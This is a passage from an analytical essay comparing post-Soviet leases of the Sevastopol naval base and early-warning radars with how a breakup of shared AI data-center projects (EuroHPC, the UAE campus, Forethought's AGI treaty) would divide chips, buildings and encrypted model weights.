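| Base | Russia leased land, shore installations and bays in Sevastopol, a test center at Feodosia, an airfield at Hvardiiske and several smaller sites. |
| Rent | $97.75 million a year, also deducted from the debt |
| Term | 20 years from 28 May 1997, then renewals of five years unless either side gave a year's notice |
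| Weapons | No nuclear weapons. At most 132 armored vehicles, 24 artillery pieces and 22 land-based combat aircraft. |
| Conduct | Russian forces had to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and laws, and needed the agreement of Ukrainian authorities for activities outside their bases. |
| Crimes | Ukrainian courts had jurisdiction, except over crimes among Russians or on duty inside the bases. |
| Disputes | A joint commission, then diplomacy |

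Volodymyr Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian naval analyst, estimated that Ukraine gave up 117 warships and patrol boats, or 32 percent of the fleet. This fits the difference of 31.7 percentage points between half the fleet and 18.3 percent. If 117 vessels made up that difference, the whole fleet had about 370, toward the low end of the early counts.

Russia paid Ukraine $521.06 million for the vessels, plus $5.449 million for half the value of ships the fleet had retired since August 1992. The larger sum averages about $4.5 million per vessel if it covered 117 vessels, and less if it also covered support craft. Two years later, Ukraine received roughly five times as much for each of its bombers.

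Accounts disagree on how many of the shore facilities Ukraine received. Zablotskyi writes that it received some 227, about a quarter, while FAS puts its share at about half. They may have counted different things, since a harbor can be counted as one facility or as many separate ones. Zablotskyi's figure is specific enough to suggest that it comes from a list.

### A rent paid in old debt

The agreement on payments provided for Russia to deduct the price of the ships from Ukraine's debt, though Felgenhauer and FAS both write that Russia paid cash. The two governments recognized a Ukrainian debt of $3,074 million from state loans, then subtracted the price of the ships and another $200 million. The agreement describes the $200 million as compensation for fissile material, so it was presumably connected with the debt relief that Russia had promised for the tactical warheads. The Jamestown Foundation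 instead counts it as money for fleet assets.

The rent came off what remained:

3,074.0 − 526.5 − 200.0 = 2,347.5 million dollars

2,347.5 ÷ 97.75 ≈ 24 years

Russia was to pay rent in money only after Ukraine's debt had been cleared. Over the 20-year lease, the rent would cancel $1,955 million and leave about $390 million of debt. At that rate, the debt would not be cleared until about 2021, four years after the lease ended, unless Ukraine also paid it down in some other way. The arrangement still had value for Ukraine, which would otherwise have had to repay the debt by the end of 2007, but it left the government with no rent to spend.

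Ukraine had acknowledged the loans in agreements of 1993 and 1995, so Pavlo Lakiychuk, a Ukrainian security analyst, went too far when he told Hromadske Radio (2024) that these were "mythical debts" for "virtual gas". One can still argue that the gas had been overpriced, or that Ukraine, with no other supplier, had little choice about what it acknowledged.

The Los Angeles Times article *Russia, Ukraine Report Agreement on Black Sea Fleet* cites an Interfax-Ukraine report that Russia was offering $72 million a year in rent and Ukraine wanted $453 million. They settled much closer to Russia's offer, about 7 percent of the way up to Ukraine's figure. For comparison, Russia was paying Kazakhstan $115 million a year for Baikonur.

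Ukraine's gains were mainly political. By signing a lease, Russia accepted that Ukraine owned the property, and three days later Yeltsin signed a friendship treaty in which both countries confirmed their existing borders. He had refused to sign it until they settled the dispute over the fleet. Felgenhauer thinks the Ukrainian government cared most about its sovereignty over Crimea and did not want a large navy that it could not maintain. On that view, the deal was sensible, because Ukraine gave up ships it could not use and rented out a harbor from which it could not remove the Russians.

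Ratification of the agreements took until 1999. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Naval Force Levels in Ukraine Codified*, Kuchma sent them to the Rada only in the year after he and Yeltsin met in Kyiv. Ukraine's 1996 constitution forbids foreign military bases, but a transitional clause allowed the temporary lease of existing ones. Fifty deputies challenged the ratification law, and in December 2000 the Constitutional Court declined to open the case.

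### Twenty-five more years for cheaper gas

The lease was due to expire in May 2017. President Viktor Yushchenko, who took office in 2005, wanted the fleet to leave then. Viktor Yanukovych, who succeeded him in February 2010, gave cheaper gas priority over the fleet's departure. He and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed an agreement extending the lease in Kharkiv on 21 April 2010.

The Verkhovna Rada (2010) ratified the agreement six days later, while opposition deputies threw eggs and smoke bombs in the chamber. The agreement extended the lease by 25 years from 28 May 2017, to 2042, with further five-year renewals. From 2017 the rent would be $100 million a year plus Ukraine's savings from a cut in the gas price that took effect immediately.

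The discount was worth far more than the rent. Russia lowered the gas price by up to $100 per thousand cubic meters, with a limit of 30 percent. A country importing 35 billion cubic meters a year would save up to $3.5 billion, or 35 times the annual rent. Part of that saving only offset the high price Ukraine had agreed to in January 2009, after Russia cut off its gas in midwinter. Russia could also withdraw the discount later, and Ukraine would then find it very hard to remove the fleet.

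Opponents argued that a presence lasting until 2042 could hardly be temporary, as the constitution required, and they had a strong case on the wording. They were also right to fear that the fleet would never leave, although it did not stay under the terms they opposed.

### The tenant takes the territory

Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protest. On 27 February armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Over the following days Russian troops surrounded Ukrainian bases and took control of airfields and roads. Some were already stationed with the fleet, and others arrived from Russia by air and sea. The fleet sank an old cruiser, the *Ochakov*, to block the channel out of Lake Donuzlav and trap Ukrainian warships inside. On 16 March, with Crimea under occupation, its new authorities held a vote on joining Russia. Vladimir Putin signed the annexation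 treaty two days later.

Putin argued that Russian troops had not invaded Crimea, because they were already there under an international agreement and had not exceeded its limit of 25,000 men. But the 1997 agreement also required Russian units to respect Ukraine's sovereignty, stay out of its internal affairs and obtain agreement for activities outside their bases. So even if his count was right, Russian marines who blockaded Ukrainian barracks broke the agreement. The operation also broke Russia's pledges in the Budapest Memorandum.

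On 31 March the lower house of the Russian parliament voted unanimously to cancel the 1997 agreements and the Kharkiv extension. The lease let a party leave at the end of a term with a year's notice, but Russia had taken the harbor, now claimed to own it, and saw no reason to rent it. Russia also withdrew the gas discount, which raised Ukraine's price by $100 per thousand cubic meters. Medvedev, by then prime minister, argued that Ukraine should repay about $11 billion in past discounts, since Russia had given them in advance for a lease period that would never begin.

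The base made the seizure much easier. Russia already had commanders there who knew the roads and the Ukrainian garrisons, and it could bring in men and equipment without at first revealing their purpose. But the lease does not explain the decision, since Russia later attacked other parts of Ukraine where it had no bases. Putin said he had acted partly to keep NATO's navies out of Sevastopol, although the lease had 28 years to run and the new Ukrainian government had not cancelled it.

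Russia's control of the harbor has not made it secure. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022, and its missiles and sea drones later forced Russia to move many of its remaining large ships to Novorossiysk, on the Russian coast. Most states still regard Sevastopol as occupied Ukrainian territory.

### Radars at the edge of the Union

Like the harbor, the warning radars could not be moved. Each scans a fixed sector of the sky for missiles, and the older type, the Dnepr, has antennas 244 meters long. The Soviet Union had placed them around its borders partly because its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defenses required new warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward. This rule was meant to prevent either country from using the radars to guide interceptors over its interior. When the Soviet Union broke up, much of that edge was outside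 Russia.

Four successor states and Latvia, which did not consider itself a successor at all, had to decide whether Russia could go on using the stations:

| Station | Operator after 1991 | Terms and payment | End date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skrunda, Latvia | Russia | Agreement of 1994; about $5 million a year | 31 August 1998 | Russia switched the radar off on time and dismantled it. |
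| Mukachevo and Sevastopol, Ukraine | Ukraine, which sent the data to Russia | Agreement of 1997; roughly $1 million a year | Early 2009 | Russia ended the agreement. It gained the disused Sevastopol station with Crimea in 2014. |
| Gabala, Azerbaijan | Russia | Ten-year lease of 2002; $7 million a year | December 2012 | Talks on a new lease failed. Russia removed equipment and left the site to Azerbaijan. |
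| Hantsavichy, Belarus | Russia | Agreement of 1995 for 25 years; no rent | None yet | The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021. |
| Balkhash, Kazakhstan | Russia | Use under military agreements of the 1990s; no reliable separate figure for rent | Around 2020 | Russia took the old radar out of service. |

The rents for the radars are small compared with the rent for a port or a launch site. Russia paid Belarus nothing, though it gave the country some relief on its energy debts when they made the agreement.

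### Latvia's closing date

Latvia regarded itself as the same state that the Soviet Union had occupied in 1940. It had not joined the CIS and did not want a share of Soviet military property. Its government therefore treated the radar station at Skrunda as a foreign military installation, and the main question was how soon the foreign army would leave.

Russia still had thousands of troops in Latvia and linked their withdrawal to the future of the Skrunda radar. The radar covered the northwestern approaches, and Russia had nothing ready to replace it. Under the agreement of 30 April 1994, the troops left by the end of that August. Russia could operate the radar for four more years and then had 18 months to dismantle it. International inspectors checked that the station was used only for its stated purpose. The United States paid to demolish a newer, unfinished Soviet radar tower, which an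 American company blew up in May 1995.

A fixed end date protected Latvia from the kind of renewal that Ukraine later granted in exchange for gas. Each extension would have kept Russian officers in the country and made it harder to join NATO, which Latvia did in 2004, and the rent was too small to justify that. When the four years ended, Latvia refused to let the radar keep operating, and Russia accepted a gap in its warning system.

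Russia finished the station at Hantsavichy in Belarus partly to replace the radar coverage it had lost in Latvia, a few hundred kilometers away. Soviet builders had started work on the station in the 1980s, and it entered service in the early 2000s. It restored much of the lost coverage, and Belarus's friendly government charged Russia nothing for it.

### Why the Gabala talks failed

Gabala had a Daryal radar, a larger and newer type with a range of around 6,000 kilometers, which covered Iran and the Indian Ocean to the south. Russia recognized Azerbaijan as the radar's owner in the 2002 lease. In 2007 Putin offered to share data from the radar with the United States as an alternative to American missile-defense sites in central Europe.

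As the lease neared its end in 2012, Azerbaijan reportedly asked for $300 million a year instead of $7 million. The increase looks like a way of asking Russia to leave. Azerbaijan had plenty of oil money and had left the Russian-led defense pact in 1999, so it needed neither the rent nor any protection the base might have brought. But it knew what Russia paid for Baikonur, so it may also have meant the figure as an opening bid.

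Russia had less need for the Gabala radar after it built a new one at Armavir, in southern Russia, that covered much of the same sector. Gabala also used a great deal of electricity and needed costly repairs. Russia stopped using it in December 2012 and let the lease lapse.

### Radars on Russian soil

The Armavir radar was one of a new series called Voronezh. Crews can assemble a Voronezh from factory-made sections in a year or two, whereas a Daryal took most of a decade to build. The first Voronezh, at Lekhtusi near St. Petersburg, began tests in December 2005 and entered full service in February 2012. Others followed at Kaliningrad, in Siberia and in the southern Urals.

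Moving a radar back from an old Soviet border costs some warning time, but not much. Lekhtusi is about 630 kilometers from Skrunda. A long-range missile travels at roughly 7 kilometers per second, so even if it flew straight along that line, the loss would be:

630 ÷ 7 = 90 seconds

A new radar with a longer range can make up for that loss. The Dnepr had a range of about 3,000 kilometers, which gave about seven minutes' warning at the same speed, and the Voronezh has a longer range.

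In 2008 Russia announced that it would stop using the two radar stations in Ukraine, which were old and controlled by a government that wanted to join NATO. Ukrainian crews ran them, so Russia could not be sure of receiving the data in a crisis. Russia could do without them because the new radar at Armavir was nearly ready. New radars at Barnaul and Orsk later replaced the one at Balkhash, in Kazakhstan, although that country was an ally and was not trying to push Russia out.

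Russia no longer needs a foreign government's permission to run the radars at the new sites, but it must defend them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged the one at Armavir.

### Allies, substitutes and price

Whether Russia could stay, and how much rent it would pay, seems to have depended on the host country's alignment. Belarus wanted Russian protection and asked for no rent. Azerbaijan, which was aligned with neither Russia nor the West, asked for rent. Latvia wanted to join the West and would not extend the agreement, although Russia had no replacement for the radar there.

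Whether Russia wanted to stay at a site depended largely on whether it had an alternative. It had none for Skrunda in 1994 and accepted a short lease with a fixed end. By 2012 it had an alternative to Gabala and could refuse to pay more for the station. Russia also gave up the Balkhash station in Kazakhstan, an ally, once it had radars on its own territory.

There are only a few cases, and the influence of the hosts' politics is hard to separate from that of Russia having substitutes, partly because Russia built its first new radars to replace stations in the less friendly countries. The Soviet-era radars were also aging, and Russia would have retired most of them eventually.

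Sevastopol fits this comparison less well. Russia had another Black Sea port at Novorossiysk and was enlarging it before 2014, but fierce winter winds make that harbor difficult to use and it could not comfortably hold the whole fleet, so Russia had a reason to keep renting Sevastopol. This does not explain the annexation, because Russia's lease already ran until 2042. Unlike the radar stations, Sevastopol had a large Russian garrison, a mostly Russian population and a history that politicians in Moscow had been invoking since 1992.

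## Data centers and model weights in shared AI projects

Russia could give up the Gabala radar in 2012 because it had already built a replacement at home. Governments now support AI projects with data centers in several countries, and a government that left such a project would have to work out what it could keep and how fast it could replace the rest. These projects have little history yet, so the evidence comes mostly from contracts, export rules and published proposals. The comparisons with Soviet assets are inferences that those documents do not make.

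### What each side would hold after a break

An AI data center houses specialized chips and has a very large power supply. Developers use the chips to train a model and later to run it for users. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, but if developers encrypt the stored weights, nobody can use them without the keys. The site also needs engineers and further supplies of chips and software.

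A break could come about because the host state seizes the site, because a foreign operator withdraws, or because the two agree to part. If the operator keeps its keys abroad, the parts would probably end up like this:

| Part | Host seizes the site | Operator withdraws | Both agree to part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Host | Host, which must find another user | Host, perhaps after paying for the building |
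| Chips | Host, whoever owns them | Their owner, if the host lets them leave | Whoever the contract names, at a reduced price |
| Weights | Host gets encrypted copies; operator keeps any copies elsewhere | Operator, which can erase the local copy | Their owner, though nobody can easily prove that the other side deleted its copies |
| Access keys | Operator | Operator | Operator, unless it agrees to share them |
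| Staff | Local staff mostly stay; foreigners probably leave | Host can try to hire them | Each employee chooses, within the contract |
| New chips and software | Suppliers and their governments, which would probably stop deliveries | Suppliers, subject to export rules | Suppliers, subject to export rules |

A host that seized a site would therefore have a working building and, for some years, working chips. It could run openly published models on them, but not the operator's encrypted ones.

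An operator's best protection against losing a model is a second copy at another site. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the company said in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its zones there. An operator would likewise lose a model if its only copy were at a seized site.

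Law can partly protect foreign data from the country that hosts it. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. But Estonia still relies partly on Luxembourg to keep its word, because whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it, as the consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM.

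### Who owns a European supercomputer

The European Union, its member states and several neighboring countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). The original 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, separates owning a machine from hosting it.

EuroHPC owns the largest machines outright, and a computing center in the host country operates them. The EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and the host state or a group of states covers most of the rest. EuroHPC's governing board may transfer a machine to the center, sell it to someone else or scrap it, but no earlier than five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. A center that takes over a machine must pay its remaining value.

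For mid-sized machines, EuroHPC and national authorities share ownership, and the EU pays up to 35 percent. EuroHPC's part passes to the host once the machine has fully depreciated. A sample contract in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* spreads the depreciation evenly over five years. Suppose such a machine cost 200 million euros and the EU paid 70 million of it. If, exceptionally, the host took over the EU's part after three years, it would owe:

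70 × (1 − 3/5) = 28 million euros

After five years it would owe nothing.

A host state cannot force an early transfer by itself. Board decisions about what happens to a machine need 75 percent of the votes. The EU has half, and the states that contributed to the machine share the other half in proportion to their contributions. A state that provided more than half of the national money can therefore block a sale, but it needs the EU's agreement to get the machine.

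Any member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice but remains responsible for commitments that EuroHPC made before the notice. The withdrawal clause does not cover machines located in the departing state. EuroHPC would still own such a machine, but the regulation requires its machines to be in a participating EU member state. The board would therefore presumably have to sell it, move it or transfer it to the local center. Countries that helped pay for machines under the previous regulation of 2018 and then left keep their votes on those machines.

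EuroHPC is due to close at the end of 2033. When it closes, hosts can take over the machines for their remaining value, and the members divide any surplus in proportion to their financial contributions. The Vienna convention's "equitable proportions" came with no such formula. EuroHPC's hosting agreements also give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, whereas Russia and Kazakhstan named no court for Baikonur. These rules should work well between states that stay in the EU and obey its court, but a host's exit from the EU would be much harder to handle.

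### European sites in several countries

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended these arrangements in January 2026 to "AI gigafactories", facilities large enough to train and run very large models. A gigafactory may have sites in several member states, but a single consortium must run them as one technical system. The EU contributes up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, participating states must at least match that, and the consortium pays the rest.

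EuroHPC owns the EU-funded share of the equipment for at least five years from the start of operations. If the consortium then takes over that share, it compensates EuroHPC for the remaining value with computing time. This is a sensible arrangement for a partner that wanted computing in the first place, much as Ukraine accepted reactor fuel in exchange for its warheads. The EU can instead put its contribution into a guaranteed purchase of computing time, in which case it owns none of the machines.

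A state that withdrew from a gigafactory spread over several countries would probably keep the building on its territory and perhaps the chips. If its site was one of the smaller ones, it would lose the fast connections that had made those chips part of a much larger computer.

Under the EU's new rules for gigafactories, a public board must approve any change in a gigafactory's ultimate control and any "relocation of critical assets outside the Union". That wording suits chips better than model weights, because someone who sends a copy of a model abroad has not relocated the original. The rules also do not settle who owns the models that customers train. They do require open models trained with free EU computing time to be widely available, so those models would not need to be divided.

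### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, the UAE's main AI company, leads a consortium with American partners, and that the first phase is a 1-gigawatt data center. The partners in this data center, called Stargate UAE, include OpenAI, Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the first chips had arrived by May 2026, when the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described that capacity as expected during the year.

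The UAE has the land and the power, but Washington decides who there may receive advanced American chips. The current rule took effect on 10 July 2026, and its text is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It keeps the license requirement for such chips but exempts these buyers:

- UAE government agencies, though not companies that the government owns
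- G42 and another Emirati company, Core42
- listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies. Otherwise they must apply to keep their exemption, which lapses automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department gives notice, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The rule does not explain what becoming an American company involves. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, plans to become American by bringing in mostly American owners. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

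If the Americans withdrew, the UAE would keep the chips it had but could lose the right to buy more. The exemption for government agencies has no end date, so a ministry could in principle keep buying, but Washington could change the rule. Much of the software also comes from American companies. Kazakhstan has the same problem with its own launch pad at Baikonur, which needs a Russian rocket.

Seizing the campus would make especially little sense while most of it is unbuilt. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026) reports plans for a Saudi project with around 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts a chip. If the campus used power at a similar rate, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would use about 110 megawatts, a ninth of the first gigawatt. American companies can also bring in their own chips, so the site may soon have many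 more. But a government that seized the first chips would risk losing the supply for the rest of the campus, and by the time the campus was complete, the first chips would be old.

Political alignment affected the terms here too, as it did with Russia's radars. The UAE gained its wider access after carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran alongside the United States, and an American official told Hindustan Times that the strikes had shown it to be a reliable ally. Washington can also withdraw access that it granted for political reasons. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fell from power in November 2026, senior members of Congress from both parties renewed their push for tighter controls on chip exports, according to Hancock.

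### Forethought's plan for shared custody

The most detailed proposals for a multinational artificial general intelligence (AGI) project come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests modeling the project on Intelsat, the organization that several governments founded to own a global satellite communications network, because AGI would mostly have commercial uses. People who design such projects often look instead to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

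Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, which it presents as work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would own the models, which companies would develop under contract.

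The main risk the plan addresses is that the United States might take over the data centers once AGI exists. The plan therefore gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

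Cryptographers have a standard way to do this, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key *k*, a large number, and hide it in a polynomial with random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points determine the whole polynomial and so reveal *k*, which is its value at zero. Five points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits them. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that the points leak no partial information.)

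A founder that left would take only its one point, which is useless by itself. The remaining eight could still decrypt the weights, even if the United States was the one that left. Four founders acting together could prevent anyone from decrypting them.

This protects weights in storage, but the chips need usable weights to run the model, and half of the chips would be in the United States. A host with physical control of those machines might copy the weights while the model runs. Special hardware can make that harder, but a government with time and good engineers would be hard to stop. The kill switches only stop machines, so they could not recover a copy once it was out.

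The American government might be able to take control of a shared project's computing without seizing a data center by force. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. It suggests that the government might use this power to monopolize the computing needed for the largest training runs without formally nationalizing any company, though experts disagree about whether that is feasible. A treaty would add a legal barrier, but the other founders would still rely on American courts or their own pressure to enforce it.

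That pressure would come largely from the supply chain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could gain access to a leading country's weights by threatening to withhold essential chipmaking parts. This is why the plan includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders. A supplier's threat is strongest before the other side has had time to build a substitute. Russia similarly needed Dnipro's engineers to maintain its missiles, but it managed without them after 2014.

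### What the plan leaves out about leaving

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. A state that left would probably keep at least physical possession of the data centers on its soil, but the project would still own the models. The draft does not provide for buying back the state's equity.

It does give some idea of how countries outside the project would be treated. They would count as "in good standing" if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some models, while others would be shut out of all AI-related trade. A state could therefore leave on tolerable terms if it did not try to build a rival, though it would lose its vote and its assured right to buy the most advanced chips.

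The voting rules may also give the partners less power than they seem to. In the main proposal, major decisions, such as releasing weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty mentions only the two thirds of the votes. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 percent on offer to newcomers, and the votes were counted without their shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The omission may just be a drafting error, but a government thinking of joining should want it fixed.

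*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a looser arrangement, in which one or more companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries and better protection against expropriation. A state could easily leave by selling its shares, but it would receive money and no technology. While it held them, its investment would depend on the government of the country where the company was based.

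### How far the Soviet comparison holds

A data center's buildings and power plants resemble Baikonur in that they can't be moved, the host can obstruct their use, and a foreign user has to pay rent or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is easier for the user of a data center, though. Russia had no launch site as far south as Baikonur, but many countries can offer the power, cooling and good connections that a data center mainly needs.

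A data center host that has encrypted weights but no keys is in a position rather like Ukraine's in 1993, when it guarded warheads that it could not launch. Even then, the host is better off because it could use the chips for other models, whereas Ukraine could only have the warheads dismantled for their uranium.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that weights can be copied. Ukraine could exchange its warheads for fuel because a warhead sent to Russia was no longer in Ukraine. A similar exchange for a model would fail, because neither the buyer nor an outside observer could be sure that the departing state had kept no copy. Copying also removes much of the reason to quarrel, since two former partners can both have the same model, as Russia and Ukraine could not with a bomber. The partners would argue instead about who else might get the model and who would have the chips and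 staff to train the next one.

This objection seems right about the weights, and it means the Soviet record is a poor guide to dividing them. It has less force against the rest of the comparison, because nobody can copy a power plant or a stock of chips, and a state with a stolen model still needs somewhere to run it.

Chips also lose value much faster than missiles did. The Soviet SS-18 served for more than thirty years. Under the five-year depreciation in the EuroHPC sample contract, chips would lose 40 percent of their book value in two years, roughly the time between the end of the Soviet Union and the Trilateral Statement. They would have no book value left after eight years, the time Russia and Ukraine spent haggling over bombers. Old chips can still do useful work after that, but a host that held them back for a better price would usually be making a mistake.

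No treaty like the NPT divides states into those that may have advanced models and those that may not. A state that kept a model after leaving a joint project would face American export rules, which Washington can change at will, and perhaps a lawsuit. Forethought's draft would create something closer to the NPT by separating countries in good standing from those that are not. But members of the AI project would decide by vote which countries were in good standing, whereas whether a state met the NPT's 1967 cutoff was a matter of record.
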